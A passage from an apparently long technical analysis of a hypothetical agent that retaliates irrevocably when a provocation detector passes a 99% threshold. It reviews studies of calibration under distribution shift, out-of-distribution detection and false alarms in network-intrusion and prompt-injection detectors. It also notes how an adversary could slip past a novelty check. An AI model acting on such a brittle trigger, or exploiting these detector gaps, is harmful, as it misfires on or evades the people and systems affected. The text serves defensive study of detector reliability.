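Image classifiers have changed since those studies, and the results are now more mixed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with three recent ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On familiar photographs, the recent models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older model, the Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but it also had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038).

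Under the shift to a newly collected version of the same test, the recent models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Hekler and colleagues explain that shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which widens the gap between the two in an overconfident model but narrows it in an underconfident one.

Recalibration that makes a classifier's confidence more reliable on familiar photographs can make it less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, and it also helped on the newly collected test set. But it made ConvNeXt's calibration worse on a harder set of photographs, chosen because an older network had misclassified them. EVA was even more fragile. On heavily distorted photographs, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the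 second-highest severity and by 0.034 at the highest.

Adjusting a model's confidence to fit familiar data can make it less accurate after a shift. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on familiar data, with an average confidence of 80%. After a shift it is right 78% of the time, with an average confidence of 77%, so by chance it is almost perfectly calibrated. Developers who see only the familiar data will choose a temperature that raises the 80% to 90%. The same temperature might raise the 77% to 87%, which is nine points too high.

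A's developers should not count on their detector being as robust as ConvNeXt. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the photographs, calibration and accuracy both worsened in every design they tested, as in the older studies. They suspect that the recent models were robust because they had been pretrained on vast amounts of similar data. Few recordings exist of one AI agent provoking another, so a provocation classifier is probably closer to the medical case, though none of these studies tested one.

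### What helps, and what it costs

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying everyday photographs, mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Most of the shifts they tested were realistic, such as a new scanner, a different group of patients or another way of staining tissue.

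Starting from a large pretrained model gave better calibration than training from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Ensembles also helped, and combining pretraining with ensembling gave the best results. Recalibrating each member of an ensemble before averaging worked better than recalibrating the average, although it often made calibration on familiar data worse.

For single models, adding some irrelevant images to the examples used for recalibration helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues used pictures of textures, about one for every ten ordinary examples, and these helped even with medical scans. Simple temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data. However, adding textures often worsened calibration on familiar data, and it frequently did harm in ensembles.

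A could copy this by including unrelated network records when choosing T. But changing the temperature affects A's decisions only as changing the threshold would. The unrelated records would probably raise T, in which case A will misfire less often on moderately unusual traffic but also ignore more attacks.

Another approach is to discourage high confidence during training. Roschewitz and colleagues combined two ways of doing this. Without later recalibration, the combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. One of the two methods, label smoothing, replaces the training target of 100% with a slightly lower one. At the strength they used, the target with two labels would be 97.5%. A detector that met this target would give 97.5% to attacks it recognised perfectly, and an agent with a 99% threshold would ignore them. If A's developers change how they train the detector,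 they have to choose the threshold again.

### When the shift is severe

None of these methods has restored calibration after a severe shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained image models on classifying satellite and aerial pictures with artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur added. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling left ECE slightly higher, at 0.403 instead of 0.400 for the models pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures, and 0.251 instead of 0.241 for the general-purpose models. Lehmann and colleagues had chosen the temperature using only clear pictures. A's developers would likewise have to choose it using data from the old conditions if they had no examples of the new ones.

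Ensembles of five models reduced the error somewhat at that level of cloud, but most of it remained. For one model, the ensemble improved calibration at the middle level and worsened it at the highest. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested the policy A would most like to rely on, withholding judgement when confidence is low. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clear pictures, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the corruption increased, and for a few models it turned slightly negative, because too many of the wrong answers were confident. The test is a limited guide to A because the corruptions were synthetic and they trained only a small classifier on top of each pretrained model, so full retraining might have done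 better. A would also set aside far more than 10% of its traffic, but a high threshold helps only if errors are less confident than correct answers, and in this test they often weren't.

Methods with a mathematical guarantee also fail when the assumptions behind it don't hold. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) studied models that predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, together with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Some of the methods use conformal prediction, which guarantees this coverage if new cases are statistically interchangeable with those used for calibration. On familiar data, the conformal methods' coverage was very close to 95%, and at least 94.6% on all seven datasets.

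Lawal and colleagues then applied the models to conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any tested specimen or an engine with a new type of fault. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% among the 11 methods that always gave a range. Tuning the methods on familiar data improved their results on that data, but those gains did not predict improvement in the new conditions.

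A twelfth method could decline to answer, and did so for 85% of the cases in the new conditions. Among the cases it answered, its coverage was close to 95% overall but only 67% on the concrete data. These models predict quantities instead of labels, so the figures don't transfer directly to A's detector. They do show how far actual coverage can be from a stated 95%, even when the method was accurate on familiar data.

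### Language models as judges

If A's developers use a language model to judge hostile intent, they could get a confidence level from the probability it assigns to the answer "hostile" or by prompting it to output a confidence level, and the two numbers may differ.

Further training can make a classifier's confidence less reliable. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned language models to answer multiple-choice questions. For Llama3-8B, a small model by current standards, expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Image classifiers showed the same pattern. Developers of a provocation classifier would probably keep training for as long as accuracy improved, which might make it slightly more accurate but far too confident. Xie and colleagues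 reduced the problem by keeping a copy of the early model and penalising the final model when its probabilities moved too far from the copy's.

This experiment measured the probabilities of answers to familiar kinds of questions. It did not test the confidence that a model states in words, or how either number changes when the model encounters a new kind of provocation. We can't infer that from the studies of image classifiers, because a language model might recognise from context that a case is unusual and lower its stated confidence. A's developers would need to test this on the model they intend to use, with unfamiliar but harmless cases.

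### What a threshold of 99% guarantees

A 99% threshold makes A retaliate exactly when s exceeds 4.6, whatever the conditions. If the detector is calibrated on data like the live traffic, no more than one alarm in 100 will be false. Since A acts on the first alarm, any retaliation then has at most a 1% chance of being a misfire.

This guarantee is about how reliable alarms are, and it doesn't limit how often harmless actions cause them. It also can't hold if A's threat deters every provocation, because then every alarm is false.

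A change in the base rate is the easiest kind of shift to correct. In the earlier example of label shift, half the actions in the training collection were attacks, compared with 20 in a million on the live link. If A knows both figures, it can raise the threshold for retaliation from s = 4.6 to s = 15.4, so that the threshold again corresponds to a 99% probability of attack. The known attack, with s = 2, would then fall far below the threshold, but the doubled migration, with s = 15.6, would still trigger retaliation.

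This correction assumes that hostile and harmless actions each look the same as before. If B's harmless behaviour has changed, A can't tell what 99% now means from the old scores and the base rate, and would need labelled examples from the new conditions. A could still raise the threshold, and there is a case for setting it according to how much harm each kind of error would do. But a higher threshold reduces the share of alarms that are false only if hostile actions still tend to score higher than harmless ones, which they don't in the logistic example.

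To check the guarantee directly, A would have to see about 300 alarms in a row without a false one before it could be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of alarms are false. A could collect these alarms only while the detector was disconnected from the retaliation, and B would have to commit about 300 detectable attacks during that trial. The result would hold only until conditions changed again.

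## Can a second detector catch unfamiliar cases before the agent responds?

Since the detector's confidence can stay high on unfamiliar actions, A could add a second detector that scores how unfamiliar each action is. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. If the first detector reports an attack but the action is too unfamiliar, A withholds the verdict and leaves the link up. The check has to finish before the trigger fires. Researchers have tested this method mostly on photographs, so we can only infer what it would do for A.

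### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label, and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as a baseline that later methods did not easily beat.

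Checking the detector's highest probability would not give A any new information. When a detector with two labels calls an action hostile, its highest probability is p, the probability that the action is hostile, which A already compares with the trigger threshold. Withholding the hostile label when p is low is the same as raising that threshold.

Other methods measure distance. Before a neural network chooses a label, it converts the input into a list of internal measurements called features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of each class in the training data and score a new input by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest average:

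M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the input's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot. The minus sign gives familiar inputs the highest scores.

For A, the features are a and b, and the class averages are the ordinary traffic and the known attack. Suppose that a and b vary independently within each class, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The squared distance is then the sum of the squared differences divided by 0.04.

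| Action | In training data | Highest probability | Squared distance to nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Yes | 99.2% | 0 |
| Known attack | Yes | 88% | 0 |
| Data migration | No | 99.2% | 7.3 |
| Doubled migration | No | Almost 100% | 149 |
| Large backup to usual servers | No | 60% | 26.5 |
| Slow theft | No | 99.5% | 0.3 |

The distance grows when the migration doubles, as an unfamiliarity score should. If familiar records follow a bell curve around their averages, about 5% of them have a squared distance above 6 and about 1% have one above 9.2. With the limit at 6, the second detector stops A from retaliating against the migration, but A also ignores about 5% of familiar attacks. Raising the limit to 9.2 makes A ignore fewer attacks, but the detector then treats the migration as familiar and A cuts the link.

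The remaining approach uses a generative model, which learns to estimate p(x), the probability of the input itself, and flags inputs for which p(x) is low. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that such models often assign high probabilities to some kinds of outlier. Earlier researchers had tried to correct this by training another network on artificially altered inputs, but Choi and colleagues found that these corrections failed on some datasets.

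### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

The table has two familiar actions and four unfamiliar ones, which makes eight pairs. Ranking by highest probability puts the familiar action first in two pairs and ties in one, so its AUROC is 2.5/8, or 0.31, which is worse than guessing. Ranking by distance gets all eight right, but only because the table puts the familiar actions exactly on their averages. On live traffic, about 88% of ordinary records would be further from the average than the slow theft.

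AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it isn't ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. It also doesn't show where to set the detector's cutoff. Researchers therefore often add a second figure, the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector mistakes for familiar when the cutoff is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Most papers call this miss rate "FPR@95", but it is not the provocation classifier's false positive rate.

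### Unsure, unusual or from elsewhere

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to these formulas will make them reliable. Confidence shows whether the classifier's output clearly favors one label, and distance shows whether the input's features are unusual. Neither shows whether the input came from a different source than the training data, because an input from elsewhere can have ordinary features and one apparently obvious label.

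Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it classified 95% of test pictures correctly, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Telling airplanes, cats and trucks apart does not require a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, and the network had not learned one, so the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

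A's second detector could have the same gap. Its training requires it to learn only the features that separate known attacks from ordinary traffic. When B restores its systems after a failure, the activity might match a known attack in all of those features, and the detector would then treat it as a familiar attack and not flag it.

Li and colleagues estimated how much a better formula could achieve by building an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They built one for each of four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A real detector never gets the unfamiliar pictures in advance, but even with them the oracles could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong,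 since a nonlinear oracle might do better, but the linear oracles still had information that A would lack.

The oracle also showed that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty and add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best exposed a given unfamiliar dataset, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one dataset made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar cases will arrive.

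A classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. A familiar photograph that contains several objects has more than one right answer, which lowers the classifier's confidence. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of stripes were unfamiliar but got confident labels, so detection was close to chance. Across 14 image models and three unfamiliar datasets, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images.

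Results were no better for language. A model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another had miss rates of 83% to 96% on sentence pairs from two other collections.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports a similar confusion between difficult and unfamiliar inputs in 56 image networks. The maximum softmax probability distinguished unfamiliar pictures from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.68.

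Generative models don't use the classifier's labels, but the density they estimate, p(x), is still not the probability that x came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar and unfamiliar data that follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly treats −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and reaches 0.92, the best possible here. Developers would need to know where the unfamiliar data lie to choose such a model deliberately.

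### Larger models, ensembles and extra examples

Larger models and more varied training data help. When Li and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability, ResNet-50, an older image network, missed 77% of the hardest unfamiliar photographs, while DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest model they tested, missed 56%. The larger model's oracle still had more than 5% error, and that error had fallen only slowly as models grew. More capable models may have since reduced it further, but these results give no reason to expect it to vanish.

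Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is another signal. It is one way to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited data. The three logistic detectors disagreed widely about B's large backup, so this signal would flag it, but it would miss the doubled migration, on which they all agreed. In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà prove a general version of this failure for ReLU networks, including ensembles of them. Under mild assumptions, the uncertainty score settles at a fixed level instead of rising as one measurement moves ever further from the training data.

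Li and colleagues add that with unlimited familiar data the members would stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, they approximated the range of models consistent with the data, and detection got worse as the training set grew.

Other results are more favorable to this approach. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty and found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, though the ranking could depend on the shift. In *probly* (2026), a model that learned continuously from a stream of data showed a brief spike in epistemic uncertainty when its inputs changed abruptly. A will also have few hostile examples, so its ensemble may keep disagreeing for longer than one trained on plentiful data.

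Developers can also use outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar inputs, as Hein and colleagues did with noise. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their datasets with new kinds of object, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers they had used. The method also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar objects. For A, this could mean more wrong verdicts whenever B changes the format of its backups.

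Adding a label for unfamiliar inputs had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen" things. The network labelled bottles and cans as unseen, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### When reliable detection is possible

These failures have a theoretical counterpart. A detector trained only on familiar data must handle whatever unfamiliar data turn up later. Theorists call this task learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that the assumptions allow.

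Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if the assumptions allow any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the two may then overlap. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

A detector can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that any finite set of familiar examples is consistent with infinitely many combinations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that the unfamiliar inputs could be almost anywhere between the examples. A detector that guards against every possibility has to reject many familiar inputs. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, every method has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some combination.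 When one input in ten is unfamiliar, that minimum is 9%, compared with 10% for a detector that calls every input familiar.

A detector can learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the two are always at least a known distance apart. It accepts only inputs that are closer than that distance to a training example. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, and as examples accumulate, it accepts nearly all familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

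Suppose A assumed a gap of 0.3 on the scale of a and b. The migration is about 0.54 from the known attack, so it would fall outside the ball around that attack. The slow theft breaks the assumption because it is only 0.1 from the ordinary traffic, and neither B nor an intruder has to keep the assumed distance.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that non-overlapping data are learnable if either the familiar or the unfamiliar data have a probability density that changes smoothly, within a known limit. With two or more measurements, it is not enough to assume only that the familiar region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two familiar inputs never leaves it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is compatible with this result, since it derives different detection features from different assumptions about the unfamiliar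 data.

A single score cannot identify the kind of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends an earlier proof to show that, except in special cases, two different kinds of unfamiliar data can produce the same distribution of scores as the familiar data.

### The best method changes with the shift

Benchmark results are consistent with the theory that no method is best everywhere. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 methods on their 56 networks, which shared one design but differed in training. The kind of unfamiliar data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and method explained another 21%, much more than either did alone. Several methods performed at or near their best on the standard network, which researchers had probably used to develop them. Among networks at least as accurate as the standard one, detection was slightly worse on those that classified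 familiar pictures more accurately.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sorted unfamiliar datasets by their distance from the training data. On a convolutional network, an older design for images, scores computed from the network's outputs did best on the nearest datasets, but scores based on the geometry of the features outperformed them as the distance grew. On vision transformers, a newer design, the leading methods mostly measured how much of an input's features a compressed description misses.

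Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier predicted a good shortlist of methods from a trained network's geometry, without any unfamiliar data. When they transferred the prediction between two related convolutional networks, the best method on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest fixed method did. The prediction transferred poorly to other designs, where a random shortlist of the same length was about as good. A's developers would therefore probably have to choose a method by testing, and the tests would be informative only if the developers had correctly guessed how B's behaviour would change.

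### Where the methods work

Defenders of out-of-distribution detection can point out that an uncalibrated score is still useful if it is lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, none of which fitted its labels. Its confidence still separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.95, because it was usually higher on the familiar ones. A classifier of film reviews also reached 0.95 when the unfamiliar inputs were reviews of other products.

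Lee and colleagues got better results with a score based on Mahalanobis distance. With the same ten kinds of object as familiar data and house numbers as unfamiliar data, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.90 and the basic distance score had 0.94. Adjusting the inputs slightly and combining features from several layers of the network raised the distance score's AUROC to 0.99. This version caught 96% of the house numbers while accepting 95% of the familiar pictures.

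These were easy cases. Detection was less accurate when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, and the detection AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern for images. A refined Mahalanobis score reached 0.96 on photographs of wild species but 0.72 on a dataset chosen to resemble the familiar classes.

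Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the methods work better than the pessimistic theorems imply because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If B's new behaviour leaves such a gap, the second detector would help A, for example by withholding the verdict on the doubled migration.

Detection also improves when developers have examples of the shift they expect. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply when a model's pretraining had included pictures from the same large collection as the unfamiliar test set. Bottles and cans were easy to detect because the network had already been trained on cups. Lee and colleagues' method can also add a new class without retraining the network, by averaging the features of some examples and updating the covariance. A's developers could add a class for data migrations this way, provided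 that later migrations resembled the ones they had collected.

### Novelty and hostility

Suppose the second detector were perfect and always knew whether an action came from a source unlike the training data. The actions on the link would still divide in two ways:

| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A known attack | A nightly backup |
| Unfamiliar | Slow theft through an everyday service | Moving archives to a new provider |

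The perfect novelty detector identifies an action's row, but A's threat depends on the column. For an action in the bottom row, A learns only that the first detector's result may be worthless. If A treated every unfamiliar action as hostile, it would cut the link because of the archives, and if it treated them all as harmless, it would not respond to the theft.

A classifier can also misfire on familiar actions. An agreement between A and B can make B's port scans harmless without making the traffic look new, so even a perfect novelty detector would not flag them.

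Unfamiliarity can still be evidence of hostility. Suppose that 1,000 of the day's million records are unfamiliar and that they include 10 of the 20 attack records. An unfamiliar record then has only a 1% chance of being hostile, but that is about a thousand times the chance for a familiar one. That 1% figure could change once B knows about the second detector. If A always withholds its verdict on unfamiliar actions, B can avoid retaliation by attacking in a way that A has never seen.

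## How often do existing attack detectors raise false alarms in new conditions?

Researchers have measured how often detectors of network attacks and malicious prompts raise false alarms under distribution shift. None of these detectors controls an irrevocable retaliation. Their false positive rates after a shift ranged from 0% to 100%. The rates stayed low when only the attacks changed, but varied widely when the harmless behaviour changed.

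Most of the studies report F1, which can hide false alarms. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are real and R is the share of attacks detected. If half the examples in a test set are attacks, a detector that labels everything hostile has a P of 0.5 and an R of 1. Its F1 is 0.67, even though it raises a false alarm on every harmless example.

### Moving a detector to another network

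Atif and Ali report the rates of both false alarms and missed attacks for detectors they moved between two networks, a testbed in Canberra and a network belonging to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Both datasets describe each connection with the same measurements, and they drew 50,000 harmless and 50,000 malicious connections from each. They trained an XGBoost model of 100 decision trees and RoBERTa, a small and now old language model that read the measurements as text.

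On the Canberra data, the two detectors performed almost equally well. XGBoost had an F1 of 0.997 and a false positive rate of 0.6%, and RoBERTa had 0.994 and 0.8%. On the Canadian data, both still caught 87% of attacks, but XGBoost flagged 27% of harmless connections and RoBERTa flagged 78%. RoBERTa's F1 fell to 0.66, slightly below what it would have scored by labelling every connection hostile. If A's developers had tested the detectors on the new network by replaying only attacks, they would have rated them equal.

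When Atif and Ali trained the detectors on the Canadian data and tested them in Canberra, both caught only 3% to 4% of attacks. The published scores imply that the detectors flagged 2% to 3% of harmless connections.

These results come from two networks and, for RoBERTa, from one training run. A third detector, a random forest, flagged between 37% and 49% of the harmless Canadian connections, depending only on the random seed used in training. Work that Atif and Ali cite found no benefit from replacing a small language model with the much larger Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B is far weaker than today's models.

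### The time-to-live cue

The cue that revealed the label in the Canberra data was the time-to-live counter. Its starting value depends on the sender's operating system and is commonly 64 on Linux and Mac computers, 128 on Windows and 255 on some network equipment. Each router subtracts one, so a packet that arrives with a value of 62 probably came from a Linux or Mac computer two routers away, whether or not it was part of an attack.

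Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, found that the sender's counter alone separated attacks from harmless traffic with an AUROC of 0.989 in their sample of the Canberra data. If a detector learned that a counter value of 62 means "attack" because the attacking machines in the laboratory were two routers away, it could flag every Linux server that B runs at that distance.

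When Atif and Ali removed suspect measurements from XGBoost's input in three stages, F1 on the Canadian network recovered only at the last stage. The error rates behind those scores are more informative. Atif and Ali report the false positive rate only for the last version, but the other two follow from F1 and the share of missed attacks:

| Measurements removed | Detection rate | False positive rate |
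|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 3% | About 38% |
| Time-to-live and packet lengths | 1.5% | About 4% |
| Those and three TCP connection measurements | 87% | 27% |

The first version was worse than guessing, because it flagged harmless connections about 11 times as often as attacks. Removing the packet lengths eliminated most of the false alarms but none of the misses. Only the third version caught most attacks, but its false positive rate was still nearly 50 times the rate in Canberra.

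The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time-to-live, since Atif and Ali give no result on the Canadian network for a detector that kept it. They also chose the third version because it did best on the Canadian network. A's developers could make that choice only if they already had labelled attacks from the new conditions, so 27% is probably optimistic for a detector chosen in advance.

### Industrial networks

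Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, ran a similar test on networks of sensors and industrial controllers. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on one dataset. On that dataset, all four detectors caught 95% of attacks and flagged less than 1% of harmless traffic. They then tested the detectors, without retraining, on traffic from two other networks.

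On Gotham, which has 104 connected devices, the detectors caught 46% to 61% of attacks. The published precision and detection rates imply that they also flagged 34% to 56% of harmless traffic. On WUSTL, an industrial control testbed, they caught 67% to 98% of attacks but flagged 98% or 99% of harmless traffic. The decision tree caught the most attacks there, but it labelled almost all traffic hostile.

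Part of the WUSTL result may come from missing data. The recordings from that network lacked four measurements (the TCP flags that mark stages of a connection), and Hakim and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros but did not test how much this contributed. A careful installer might avoid this problem, but a similar one could occur on A's link if B's new routers stopped reporting a measurement the detector relied on.

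Port numbers identify the service a connection is for, but they can also reveal which dataset a record came from. To keep the detectors from using this known shortcut, Hakim and colleagues gave them only four broad categories of port. The decision tree still relied most on one of these categories, the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attacks in the training data but only 0.42% of attacks in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. This difference helps explain the missed attacks, but because Hakim and colleagues compared only attack traffic, it doesn't explain the false alarms.

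Labelled examples from the new network helped some detectors. With 14,805 examples from Gotham, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One neural network improved with 2,961 examples but got worse with more, and another never improved. Hakim and colleagues report only F1 for this experiment, so it isn't clear whether the gains came from fewer false alarms or fewer misses.

The WUSTL test also shows how much F1 depends on the mix of examples. The decision tree scored 0.53 on a sample with extra attacks and 0.13 on the natural mix, but it flagged about 99% of harmless traffic in both.

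### New attacks on a familiar network

In the next test, only the attacks were clearly new. Bouke and colleagues used a week of recordings from one controlled network. When they mixed the days at random, LightGBM, a tree-based detector, caught 99.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. They then trained it on Monday to Thursday and tested it on Friday, when the attacks were port scans and floods of traffic from many machines. The earlier days only partially represented these attacks.

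LightGBM's detection rate fell to 8% and its false positive rate to 0.02%. The best detector in the test, a random forest, caught 28% of Friday's attacks and flagged 0.06% of harmless traffic. Bouke and colleagues also trained versions on a small set of measurements based on entropy, which reflects how varied the traffic is. These versions raised more false alarms, but their false positive rates also fell on Friday, from 4–5% to a little over 2%. False positive rates probably fell because Friday's harmless traffic came from the same network as the training data.

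Bouke and colleagues then replayed all of Friday's 703,000 connections in order. During the floods, when attacks made up 46% to 99% of the traffic, LightGBM caught at most 0.5% of them. It did better on the port scans, catching 10% to 25%. Over the whole day it still tended to score attacks above harmless traffic, with an AUROC of 0.86, but most attacks scored below the threshold. Recalculating the threshold from the training data made no difference. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but choosing it well would have required labelled examples from Friday.

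F1 was also misleading when Bouke and colleagues withheld whole families of attack from training. The detection rate on those families fell to zero, but F1 stayed above 0.998 because they had weighted it by class size and most of the examples were harmless.

A false positive rate of 0.02% is low for a detector that only sends alerts, but on A's link it would still mean about 200 false alarms a day.

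### Many detectors, and one month in the field

In *IDSMorph*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with 16 earlier ones on 14 datasets. When they trained the earlier detectors on one dataset and tested them on the others, F1 fell by an average of 55 points out of 100. Even after they fine-tuned the detectors on 5% of the new network's data, the losses exceeded 34 points. In a related test that varied the amount of new data, the earlier detectors' false positive rates exceeded 45%.

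Fu and colleagues don't report detection rates alongside these false positive rates, and they had an interest in their own system doing well. Their comparison is still rough confirmation that false alarms are common after detectors are moved to a new network, and not just for the detectors that Atif and Ali or Hakim and colleagues chose.

IDSMorph itself lost no more than a point. After installation, it learns the normal use of each service by finding the largest group of similar connections, and it keeps updating what it has learned. Fu and colleagues ran it for a month in a research organisation while a team of testers attacked at times they chose. It processed 2.27 billion records, of which fewer than 0.0005% were malicious. It caught all the recorded attacks, and 99.99% of its alarms were real, which implies roughly one false alarm in the month.

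This is by far the best of these results and the only one from a working network. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their records of the staged attacks don't prove that all the other traffic was harmless. The method also needs harmless use to outnumber attacks in each group, and it has little data when a service is rarely used. It would probably work less well for A, because A watches a single neighbour, B, and has few others to compare B with when judging whether a new habit is normal.

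### Malicious prompts

Malicious-prompt detectors look for text that tries to override a language model's instructions. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim tested them on several kinds of harmless prompts. Their best detector, which they built on the small language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts from familiar sources.

The detector flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions, and 48% of 600 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim wrote to look like attacks. They selected the public prompts for topics such as security and instructions, so neither figure estimates the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. A detector on A's link might still receive many messages like these. For example, if B finds a flaw in the shared software and writes to warn A, a helpful warning will describe the attack.

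The share of public prompts that DeBERTa flagged varied with their source and wording. It flagged 37% of the prompts from one collection, 18% from another and 5% from a third. It also flagged 59% of public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to act as someone, and 25% of the rest. Security vocabulary itself causes some of the false alarms. A hand-written list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of attacks in the familiar test data but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts.

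As described earlier, retraining on harmless prompts that resembled attacks helped mainly with similar prompts. Shire and Kim added 419 of them, with these results:

| Detector | Prompts written to look like attacks | Prompts from public collections |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48% → 1.2% | 46% → 39% |

The drop from 46% to 39% varied too much across training runs to be statistically significant. A developer who tested the new version only on the specially written prompts would have concluded that the false alarms were gone.

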